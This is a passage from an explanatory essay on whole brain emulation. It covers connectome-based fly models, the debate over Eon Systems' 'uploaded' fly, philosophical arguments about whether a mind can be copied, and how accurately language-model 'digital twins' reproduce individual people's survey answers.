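The most successful model of the fly brain uses much less detail. In Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest models of a cell that spikes. It behaves rather like a leaking bucket that tips over when the water reaches a line. Incoming spikes raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which meanwhile leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. For neuron *i*, the rule is:

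d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*)) / *T*

Here *v*ᵢ is the neuron's voltage, *V* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g*ᵢ is the input arriving from other neurons. *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage leaks. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, drops back to −52, and cannot respond again for 2.2 milliseconds. Whenever another neuron *j* fires, *g*ᵢ jumps by an amount *w*ⱼᵢ and then fades over about 5 milliseconds. The size of the jump comes from the connectome:

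*w*ⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if neuron *j* excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images, and that prediction determines the sign.

In these equations, a spike through a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, so about 160 synapses would have to deliver spikes at the same moment. In practice, many neurons send several spikes each, and their effects add up before they leak away.

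Shiu and colleagues took nearly all their numbers from earlier work. They tuned only the 0.275-millivolt value, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make the neuron controlling a feeding muscle fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

### What the fly model predicted

The model contains 127,400 neurons, all that people had proofread in that version of the map. The finished map has about 140,000. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, responded in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it responded strongly in only 1 run out of 100.

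The researchers then tested the model's predictions on living flies. Using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would move the mouthpart, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 moved the mouthpart. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because only 14 types had any effect. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm.

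Some correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was concentrated enough, and experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, one group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 synapses onto a key cell. The model correctly predicted that the group would not activate this cell strongly, although someone looking only at the wiring could easily have guessed that it would.

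Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Excluding the 106 light-activation tests, 84 per cent agreed.

Some of the model's failures point to what it is missing. Its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, and the model made wrong predictions about some cells that work by inhibition. The model also has no neuropeptides, and it failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene in those cells that is needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been switched off.

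Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's assumption that glutamate, the main transmitter of about 24 per cent of the fly's neurons, is always inhibitory. When they made it excitatory instead, without changing the wiring, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the light-activation test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

These results show that a connectome and a few crude assumptions can explain how a fly turns a taste or touch into a movement. They cover only two well-studied circuits, and each simulation lasted one second.

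### A model with as many neurons as a human brain

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain contains. The simulation takes about two minutes to compute one second of brain activity, so a full day would take about four months.

But nobody has a human connectome, so the team estimated the wiring from MRI scans. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average. MRI can show thick bundles of fibres running between regions, but not which of those neurons connect with which, so the individual connections in the model are guesses that fit the broad pattern. Zanichelli and colleagues regard simulations of this size as feasibility tests. They show that computers can handle the number of neurons, but a model with the right number of neurons and guessed connections is not close to being a copy of any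 particular person.

Computing power is no longer the main hardware problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, or 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain, which is several times what the largest single AI chip holds. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange spikes. The hardware for this exists, but it is expensive.

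A "digital twin brain" is a model fitted to one living person and updated as new measurements arrive. Jianfeng Feng, of Fudan and Warwick, and his colleagues published a review of these models in 2026. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, they argue that fidelity depends on how much of a living brain researchers can measure, and not simply on how many neurons they can simulate.

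### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. It walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats, while lights flicker across a picture of its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

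Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the fly combines parts other researchers had already published. The brain is mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works for Eon. A second model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, represents the part of the visual system that detects motion. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator.

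The parts exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a small number of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. If the ones that trigger grooming are active, the body starts its grooming routine. Walking works the same way. The brain model can signal the body to go forward or turn, but a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.

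A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a few. It also left out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. Eon itself called the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it had so little influence on behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) pointed out that the simulated insect doesn't fly. It also has no hunger, hormones or memory.

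Andregg also claimed that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not say what the number measured. Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure for their 164 predictions. If Andregg took it from them, it describes a brain model without a body, tested mostly on whether activating certain neurons moves the mouthpart. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives 95 per cent for the 2024 model, which matches the result of the light-activation test alone. Neither number would measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

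Neuroscientists objected quickly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that because the body can already walk, groom and feed, a short script could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would have the body groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex agreed that the word "upload" was hype but still thought the experiment was worth celebrating.

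Eon partly conceded, acknowledging in its technical post that the fly does not prove that structure alone can recover an animal's full behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter, for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replied that, in that case, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

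The critics are right that the simulated fly is not an emulation. It has no plasticity, no interacting neuromodulators and no neurons divided into compartments, so it falls short of the minimum that Shiu helped Zanichelli and colleagues set. Joining a brain model to a body is still useful, because researchers can then study how the simulated brain reacts to the results of its own commands.

### The digital sphinx

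About two weeks after Eon's announcement, scientists at the University of Washington posted an experiment they had begun the previous December. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and made the body walk.

They built a network from the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses. The fly body had 148 sensors that reported the position and movement of its legs, and the team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They kept the worm network fixed and trained only the artificial one, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. The score measured how closely the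 fly's leg movements matched those of real walking flies.

The virtual fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the trained network did all the learning and that the worm's wiring only supplied it with a varied mix of changing signals.

Evidence for a claim is strong when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. A faithful model of a fly's brain would make a fly body walk, but a model of a worm's brain did too, so walking is weak evidence that a brain model is good. Shiu and colleagues ran a much more informative test by shuffling the connection strengths. MN9 responded in 100 per cent of runs with the real strengths and 1 per cent with shuffled ones. That is good evidence that the wiring matters to this reflex, though it doesn't show that the whole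 model is faithful.

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 along with three reviews. Its editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis. The first reviewer noted that Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would do just as well, but never tried one. The reviewer also wanted them to shuffle the worm's wiring and to extend their warning to any model with many adjustable settings. The second and third reviewers doubted that the result was entirely meaningless. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm for walking. The third reviewer also suspected that a similar result would be harder to get with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as finding the way by sight.

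These objections weaken the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing in particular. The main lesson still holds, because a worm's rhythm would not make the model a copy of a fly. Another virtual fly, described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, uses no connectome. A network trained on recordings of real flies controls its walking and flight.

It is less clear how far the lesson applies to Eon. The Transmitter reported that the company joined its parts with deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's own post describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, a trained controller produced the lifelike leg movements. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

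Similar designs can make sense in engineering. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) uses BAAIWorm's 136 neurons, with their synapses fixed, to help control a robot. The developers trained only the networks that feed camera images into these neurons and turn the neurons' activity into robot movements. That is fine if the goal is a working robot, but we would learn little about worms from its success.

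### Better tests

The third eLife reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't deliberately built one. One answer is to shuffle the wiring, retrain the rest of the model, and see whether it still produces the behaviour. If it does, the behaviour didn't depend on the connectome's specific wiring.

Researchers can also switch off the same neuron in the model and in the animal, then compare the results. A system that only copies walking is unlikely to pass this test by accident, because nothing in it would make it fail in the way a damaged fly does. Zanichelli and colleagues would also test whether the model predicts neural activity that the modellers had not used to fit it, and how it behaves in a body. Preserving Hope adds that an uploaded fly should cope with new situations as the original would have, and should show known patterns of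 brain activity, such as the one that tracks which way a fly is facing.

Researchers have not agreed on a common set of tests. After the Eon episode, Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and measures of success. Eon is drafting its own framework. A shared standard would be more convincing if groups without a product to promote also ran the tests.

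### Learning over days

None of the fly tests required the model to remember anything for long. The connection strengths *w* in its equations never change. Only the voltages and incoming signals change, and both fade to almost nothing within about a tenth of a second after the input stops. Neurons connected in a loop can keep one another firing and hold information, such as the direction the fly is facing, for longer. Once that activity stops, the model returns to exactly its earlier state.

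If everything else worked, a human emulation whose synapses could not change might recall the original person's childhood, but it could not remember a conversation the next day, learn a new job or get to know anybody. It might still be useful for short experiments, such as testing how a drug changes its activity over a few seconds.

Adding plasticity is harder than reproducing a single reflex. A destructive scan can at best capture the strengths of synapses at one moment, and nobody can repeat it a week later to see how they have changed. Some synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and computer models have long included rules of this kind. But in a real brain the change may also depend on dopamine or other modulators, and lasting memories can require new proteins and new synapses. Modellers would have to know which rules apply to which synapses.

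Small mistakes can also build up. If a faulty rule made a synapse 1 per cent too strong each day, and the error compounded, after a year the synapse would be about 38 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have ways of pulling their activity back towards a normal range, so a model would need roughly accurate versions of these too.

Checking the result is just as difficult. To check a simulated week of learning, researchers would ideally record the same neurons for a week, but most large recordings last minutes or hours. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating that week would take more than two years.

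The digital twin brains described in the Warwick review may offer a way around part of the problem. While the person is alive, researchers can measure the brain again and update the model without knowing exactly how the brain learned. But the tools that can measure a whole living human brain do not show single synapses, and the updates end when the person dies.

### What small animals could settle

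Supporters of emulation reply that researchers can test which of the missing details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to study worms, larval zebrafish and flies in as much detail as possible, recording activity and mapping structure and molecules in the same individuals. Modellers could then remove gap junctions, neuropeptides or cell shape from a model one at a time and see when it stops predicting what the animal does.

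There are already signs that this could work. Usnea's problems suggested that neuropeptides were involved, and an experiment supported this. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they thought would take thousands of hours of experiments. The newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked.

Bing Brunton and John Tuthill, two of the scientists behind the sphinx, have themselves modelled the fly's nerve cord to look for the circuit that produces its walking rhythm. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that an independent team found another likely circuit by combining wiring data with optogenetics. Brunton and Tuthill object to careless claims, but they expect well-grounded virtual animals to be useful.

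Andregg, too, sees modelling neurons as the largest uncertainty and scanning as a known engineering problem. That seems fair, though the cost of scanning a human brain matters too. It also means that the company's confidence about copying human minds depends on the part of the work that scientists understand least.

Results from small animals will apply only partly to people. Worms depend unusually heavily on signals outside synapses, and they differ too little from one another to show what makes one individual different from another. In mammals, researchers are unlikely to record every neuron in the foreseeable future, so they would have to infer what most cells do from their structure and molecules. If copies of worms, fish and flies all need a certain biological detail to work, copies of people probably need it too. But a detail that none of them needs could still matter in the human cortex,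 so researchers would next have to test it in mice.

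## Could copying a mind be impossible in principle?

Better technology could remove practical obstacles such as slow microscopes and missing measurements, but some philosophers and scientists suspect that no technology could remove every obstacle to copying a mind. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) counts something as possible if the laws of physics allow any technology to do it, even one that nobody could build in the next thousand years. By that standard, copying a mind isn't impossible just because it is expensive or difficult.

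### The argument that it is possible

The philosopher David Chalmers, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short argument that emulating a brain would produce human-level intelligence. Without its dates, it has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. A computer could emulate this machine closely enough to reproduce, at least roughly, the behaviour it produces.
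3. A computer that did this would be as intelligent as a human being.

If all three are true, a suitable computer could have a human's mental capacities. Chalmers also predicts that people will be able to build such a computer within centuries, and will do so unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them.

The first premise is plausible because every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense. To support the second, Chalmers claims that computers can simulate the physics of tiny particles as closely as anyone likes, so they could simulate a brain particle by particle if there were no easier way, though nobody plans to do that. Sandberg (2013) points out in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that the builders of an emulation would not necessarily have to understand the brain they copied. The third premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures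 intelligence only by behaviour.

This argument is more modest than computationalism, the view that having a mind is nothing more than carrying out the right computations, whatever the material. Someone could accept all three premises and still think the computer would have no inner life.

Chalmers also sorts earlier critics by the premise they reject. J. R. Lucas rejected the first, arguing from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Dualists who believe that something non-physical helps control the brain reject it too. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose rejected the second, arguing that no computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block doubted that even a perfect emulation would have a mind.

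Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. That would allow artificial minds, but not minds that run as programs on ordinary computers. As for dualism, Chalmers sees little evidence that anything non-physical controls behaviour in a way that a computer couldn't imitate, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

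### Chemistry and living bodies

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in *Mind uploading* (2014), warning against confusing a simulation of a process with the process itself. A computer model of photosynthesis doesn't turn sunlight into food, so a computer model of thinking might not think.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) replies that whether a simulation shares a property with the original depends on the property. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another. Simulated arithmetic, chess and code review also seem to be real, since they produce information. The same seems true of controlling a body, which the brain does mostly by sending signals that a computer with the right connections could also send. It is much less clear whether a simulated brain would feel pain or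 experience the taste of coffee.

Pigliucci's second point is that neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, and that they couldn't do these things if their chemistry were too different. He thinks that silicon is the only alternative to carbon for building complex molecules, and that nobody knows whether silicon neurons would work as well.

This would matter a great deal to Moravec's robot surgeon, who replaces living tissue piece by piece, but less to a program, which only has to change the numbers that represent synapses. The program still needs the right rules for changing them. As a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) points out, nobody knows which parts of the brain's chemistry a model has to include. Including everything would amount to making another biological brain, and leaving something out risks losing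 a part that matters. This is a good reason to expect the work to be difficult, but it doesn't show that copying a mind is impossible.

Other philosophers argue that having a body is part of having a mind, a view known as embodied mind theory. In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) thinks the need for a body would be a small problem. A team that could emulate an entire brain could surely also give it a real or virtual body and some objects to interact with.

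### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum has other doubts, even though he assumes that every mental event is a physical event and that a computer could, in theory, compute whatever neurons do. He asks which of the brain's properties an emulation would have to copy.

He argues that the wiring is not enough to copy a mind. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady spiking to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, excited or calm, probably without changing any connections. A copy made from the wiring alone might therefore lack some of the traits people consider most their own, such as patience or energy.

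Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. If they accept what he calls the biological theory, on which consciousness requires the particular biological machinery of brains, then no program could be conscious. They could instead still hold that a mental state is defined by its function, but that the parts that perform this function are smaller than neurons. Emulation would then remain possible in principle but would need far more data. It would also lose its main attraction, that researchers could copy a brain without understanding all of it. Mandelbaum thinks that if every molecule mattered, the calculation might be too large for any computer.

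The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who expects a connectome to be enough, but the main plans for emulation already include more than the connectome. Level 6 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table includes neurotransmitter concentrations, and Zanichelli and colleagues require neuromodulation in their minimum standard.

The extra data might also be manageable. If each of 86 billion neurons needed 100 more numbers to describe its chemistry, the total would be 8.6 trillion, less than a tenth of the number of synapses. If every synapse needed its own 100 numbers, the total would be at least 10¹⁶, which is large but far less than describing every molecule would require. Measuring these values would probably be much harder than storing them.

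Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation without feelings might do nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might want nothing and never start a task. Many philosophers think that a system without desires couldn't have beliefs either. Such emulations would be what Mandelbaum calls "giant calculators", which people would neither understand nor know how to control.

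This part of the argument is weaker. A thirsty animal drinks because of what happens in its brain and body. An emulation that reproduced those processes would send the commands for drinking, whether or not it felt thirsty. If it sat idle, the modellers would have left out something that affects behaviour. Mandelbaum could answer that the missing thing is the feeling itself, but he assumes that feelings are physical events, so a sufficiently detailed model should reproduce their effects.

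He doesn't claim to have proved that emulation is impossible. He recommends "healthy skepticism" and accepts that the biological theory may be false.

### Could quantum physics forbid exact copies?

Aaronson considers a possible obstacle from physics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives either 0 or 1, with odds that depend on α and β, and the rest of the information is lost. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of a qubit in an unknown state.

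The proof is short. Suppose that a device could copy both ordinary values, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the device must treat each part of a combination as it would treat that part alone. Given the combination, it would produce:

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

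These can match only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit was never in a combination. So if the details that make a person act as they do were stored in qubits, no scanner could duplicate them exactly. It might still be possible to move them, using a procedure called quantum teleportation, which recreates an unknown state somewhere else but destroys the original.

Aaronson finds the evidence overwhelming that the brain computes and stores information in non-quantum ways, partly because delicate quantum states wouldn't last long in hot, wet tissue. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't prevent copying, since a copy could use a random-number generator with the same odds.

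Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", may have survived from the early universe without leaving any trace from which an observer could learn their state, or even the odds of each outcome of measuring them. A photon carrying a freebit might hit an electron in the brain and disturb a few molecules near an ion channel. That could make a neuron fire when it otherwise would not, and the effect might grow until the person made a different decision. An outside observer could then not predict the person's choices, even as probabilities.

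For this to be true, freebits would have to exist and reach the brain. Light left over from the early universe is one candidate, but someone deep in a mine would be shielded from it. Their effect would also have to grow fast enough to change a decision without disturbing anything else an observer could measure. Nobody knows whether either condition holds. Aaronson remains sceptical of the idea, but presents it as an open scientific question that physicists and neuroscientists could make progress on.

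One critic thought there was no need to invoke the no-cloning theorem, because brains are hard to predict for many ordinary reasons. Aaronson replied that enthusiasts can always imagine a future machine that overcomes a practical obstacle, so only a law of physics could rule out copying permanently.

Even if freebits exist, they would only prevent an exact copy of one particular brain. Aaronson treats that as a different goal from simulating "some brain-like entity able to pass the Turing test". A stray photon doesn't erase a person's memories or skills, so a copy that missed the photon could still have them. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard, that a copy should do only what the original might have done, allows for differences of this size.

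### Is the brain the right kind of system?

In *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer*, the physicist Richard Jones (2016) objects for a different reason. He explains that engineers design chips so that each electrical state clearly stands for a 0 or a 1, which lets them ignore what individual electrons are doing. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason why its activity should correspond to digital logic in any simple way. If it doesn't, a model of the brain would have to track its molecules, which he thinks no conceivable computer could do.

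A rough calculation supports Jones on the last point. A brain is mostly water, and 1,200 cubic centimetres of water contain about 4 × 10²⁵ molecules. Storing one byte per molecule would take about 2,500 times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025.

But an emulation doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Meteorologists use computers to model the atmosphere, which isn't a computer, and they don't track every molecule of air. Modellers of the brain likewise depend on scale separation, which means that they can reproduce its larger-scale behaviour without simulating the finest details. Evolution may well have produced this separation. Heat jostles the brain's molecules, and cells keep replacing them, so a brain that depended on the exact position of each one could hardly work reliably. The fly model also succeeded with very simple neurons, which is encouraging at least for reflexes,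 though human learning might still depend on much finer details.

A common argument for the second premise relies on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle from the 1930s about what computing machines can do. Pigliucci (2013), following the Turing scholar Jack Copeland, says that philosophers who use this argument misread the thesis. It covers procedures that someone could carry out by mechanically following fixed steps. It doesn't guarantee that a computer can calculate the behaviour of every physical object.

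Pigliucci is right about this, so the second premise has to depend on physics, specifically on whether the brain contains any process that computers can't approximate closely enough. Penrose thinks it does, but evidence that the brain works classically counts against his view.

### Ability without feeling

A copy might reason just like the original and feel nothing. Whether that could happen depends on what makes a mental state conscious, and Mandelbaum compares three theories. In higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. In global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a good enough emulation could be conscious under either of them, but not under the biological theory.

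Ned Block defends the biological theory partly with a memory experiment. People who briefly see three rows of four letters can report only three or four of the twelve. But if a cue then picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can report, so consciousness can't just be the availability of information to other mental processes. Other researchers interpret the result differently. Even if Block is right, the experiment is evidence against certain functional theories, but it doesn't show that consciousness needs living neurons.

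In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a particular physical system, so nobody could extract it as a pattern and run it elsewhere. He thinks an unconscious upload would be pointless as a way to survive, and a conscious one would have its own consciousness, not the original person's.

Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so silicon is no more mysterious. He asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and keep saying that they were conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, the person might, for example, lose all experience of colour and sincerely insist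 that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that hard to believe too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain.

His argument is persuasive but not conclusive. He assumes that perfect replacement parts are possible, which is part of what Pigliucci doubts. A supporter of the biological theory could also accept the odd result that people with artificial neurons would be badly mistaken about their own experience. No test could settle the dispute, because the copy would claim to be conscious either way.

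If the material does matter, engineers might use hardware that is more like a brain. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) suggests neuromorphic hardware, which has physical parts that work like neurons and synapses. Mandelbaum would call a sufficiently brain-like machine a rebuilt brain rather than an emulation, and expects it to be even harder to make.

Someone who hopes to survive death by uploading has good reason to care about this, but an employer who only wants the work done might not. Chalmers notes that machines with superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

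### Which copies would be affected?

The objections would affect emulation in very different ways.

| If this is true | Premise in doubt | What it would mean for emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Something non-physical helps to control behaviour | 1: the brain is a machine | Impossible, unless a computer could imitate its effects |
| The brain relies on processes that no algorithm can reproduce | 2: a computer could emulate the brain | Impossible on ordinary computers |
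| Behaviour depends on chemistry that the wiring doesn't show | 2, for models based on wiring alone | Possible, but only with much more data |
| Every molecule matters | 2, in practice | Possible in principle, but far beyond any foreseeable computer |
| Freebits influence decisions | 2, for exact copies of a particular brain | Approximate copies possible, exact ones impossible |
| Consciousness requires living tissue | 3, only if intelligence includes feeling | Possible, but the emulation would feel nothing |

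None of these objections would rule out copying a skill. An AI agent that follows an engineer's rules for reviewing code contains no model of the engineer's brain, so it makes no difference whether that brain is computable or what the engineer feels.

Behavioural copies would also remain possible, because they depend on patterns in what people say and do. Freebits could limit how well a copy predicts a close decision, but people are often predictable without anyone knowing the state of their neurons. If the biological theory is true, a behavioural copy on a computer could answer messages as a person would, but it wouldn't feel anything about the people it was writing to.

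## How well can a person be copied from words, records and brain scans?

Developers can build a behavioural copy of a person by giving a language model a record of what the person has said or written, without measuring the person's brain. They then ask the model new questions. Researchers have tested thousands of these copies against the people they represent. Many score well, but a model can also get a surprisingly good score by answering as a typical person would.

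### How developers make a copy

Most developers use prompting. Before each question, they give the model material from the person, such as an interview, a long list of survey answers, or a collection of messages and posts, along with an instruction to answer as that person. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the same model can imitate one person and then another. Some developers instead use fine-tuning, which changes the model by training it further on people's answers.

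Either way, the person's own words determine only part of each answer. The model fills in the rest using what it has learned from an enormous amount of text about how people in general think and talk. Suppose someone mentions in an interview that they are enrolled in school, and a survey later asks whether they have a supervisor at work. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. That guess is sensible, but it would be equally sensible for most other students.

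### A thousand interviews

The best-known test of the method is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and the average transcript had about 6,500 words. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated all three.

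The repeat was necessary because people don't always agree with themselves. Participants gave the same survey answer both times on only 81 per cent of questions, so it would be unfair to expect a copy to match all of their first answers. Park and colleagues therefore reported normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the copy matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later

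If a person repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the copy matches 68, the normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The copies in the study also averaged 0.85, but they matched 69 per cent of answers, not 85 per cent.

Copies based only on a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Copies based on interviews scored about 0.14 higher, but they were no more accurate in the economic games.

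A copy with a normalised accuracy of 1 isn't necessarily perfect, and a copy can even score higher than 1. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question four times out of five, at random. Any two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. A copy that always answers "yes" will agree with them 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 80/68, or about 1.18, because it is more consistent than the person.

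### Guessing the typical person

A model can score well with no information about any individual. In an invented example, five people rate their trust in the police from 1 to 7. One model answers 4, the average, for everyone. A second model captures every difference between the five people but always answers one point too high.

| Person | Own answer | Model that always gives the average | Model that is always one point too high |
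|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carl | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dina | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average error | | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's 6-point length. The first model scores higher on this measure, even though it gives Ana and Eve the same answer. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have copies that give higher answers. It is undefined when a model gives everyone the same answer, but researchers usually count it as 0. The second model has a perfect correlation, and a simple correction would make its answers perfect too.

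Normalised accuracy has the same weakness. If 70 per cent of people choose the most common answer to each question, and people repeat 80 per cent of their answers when asked again, a model that always picks the most common answer scores 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875. That is higher than the copies scored in the 2024 study, although the real survey questions may have been harder to guess. A copy's score therefore means little without the score of a model that lacks the personal material.

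Correlations can also mislead, depending on how researchers calculate them. One method compares a copy's answers with the original person's answers across many questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that family matters than that they enjoy queuing, so even a generic copy would score well on this measure. Another method takes a single question and compares the copies' answers with the originals' answers across many people, which shows whether the copies reflect differences between people.

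### Five distortions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a much lower correlation of the second kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with copies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a particular article or apply for a certain job. Each copy answered the same questions as the person it copied.

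| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None; answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None; the model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. It raised the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which is still low. At that correlation, the copies' answers can account for about 4 per cent (0.197 squared) of the differences between people.

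Peng and colleagues found five systematic distortions. First, the copies were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a copy's answers were usually closer to the model's default answers than to those of the person it copied. Second, the copies were stereotyped. The full copies' answers were even closer to those of copies built only from demographic facts than to the model's defaults.

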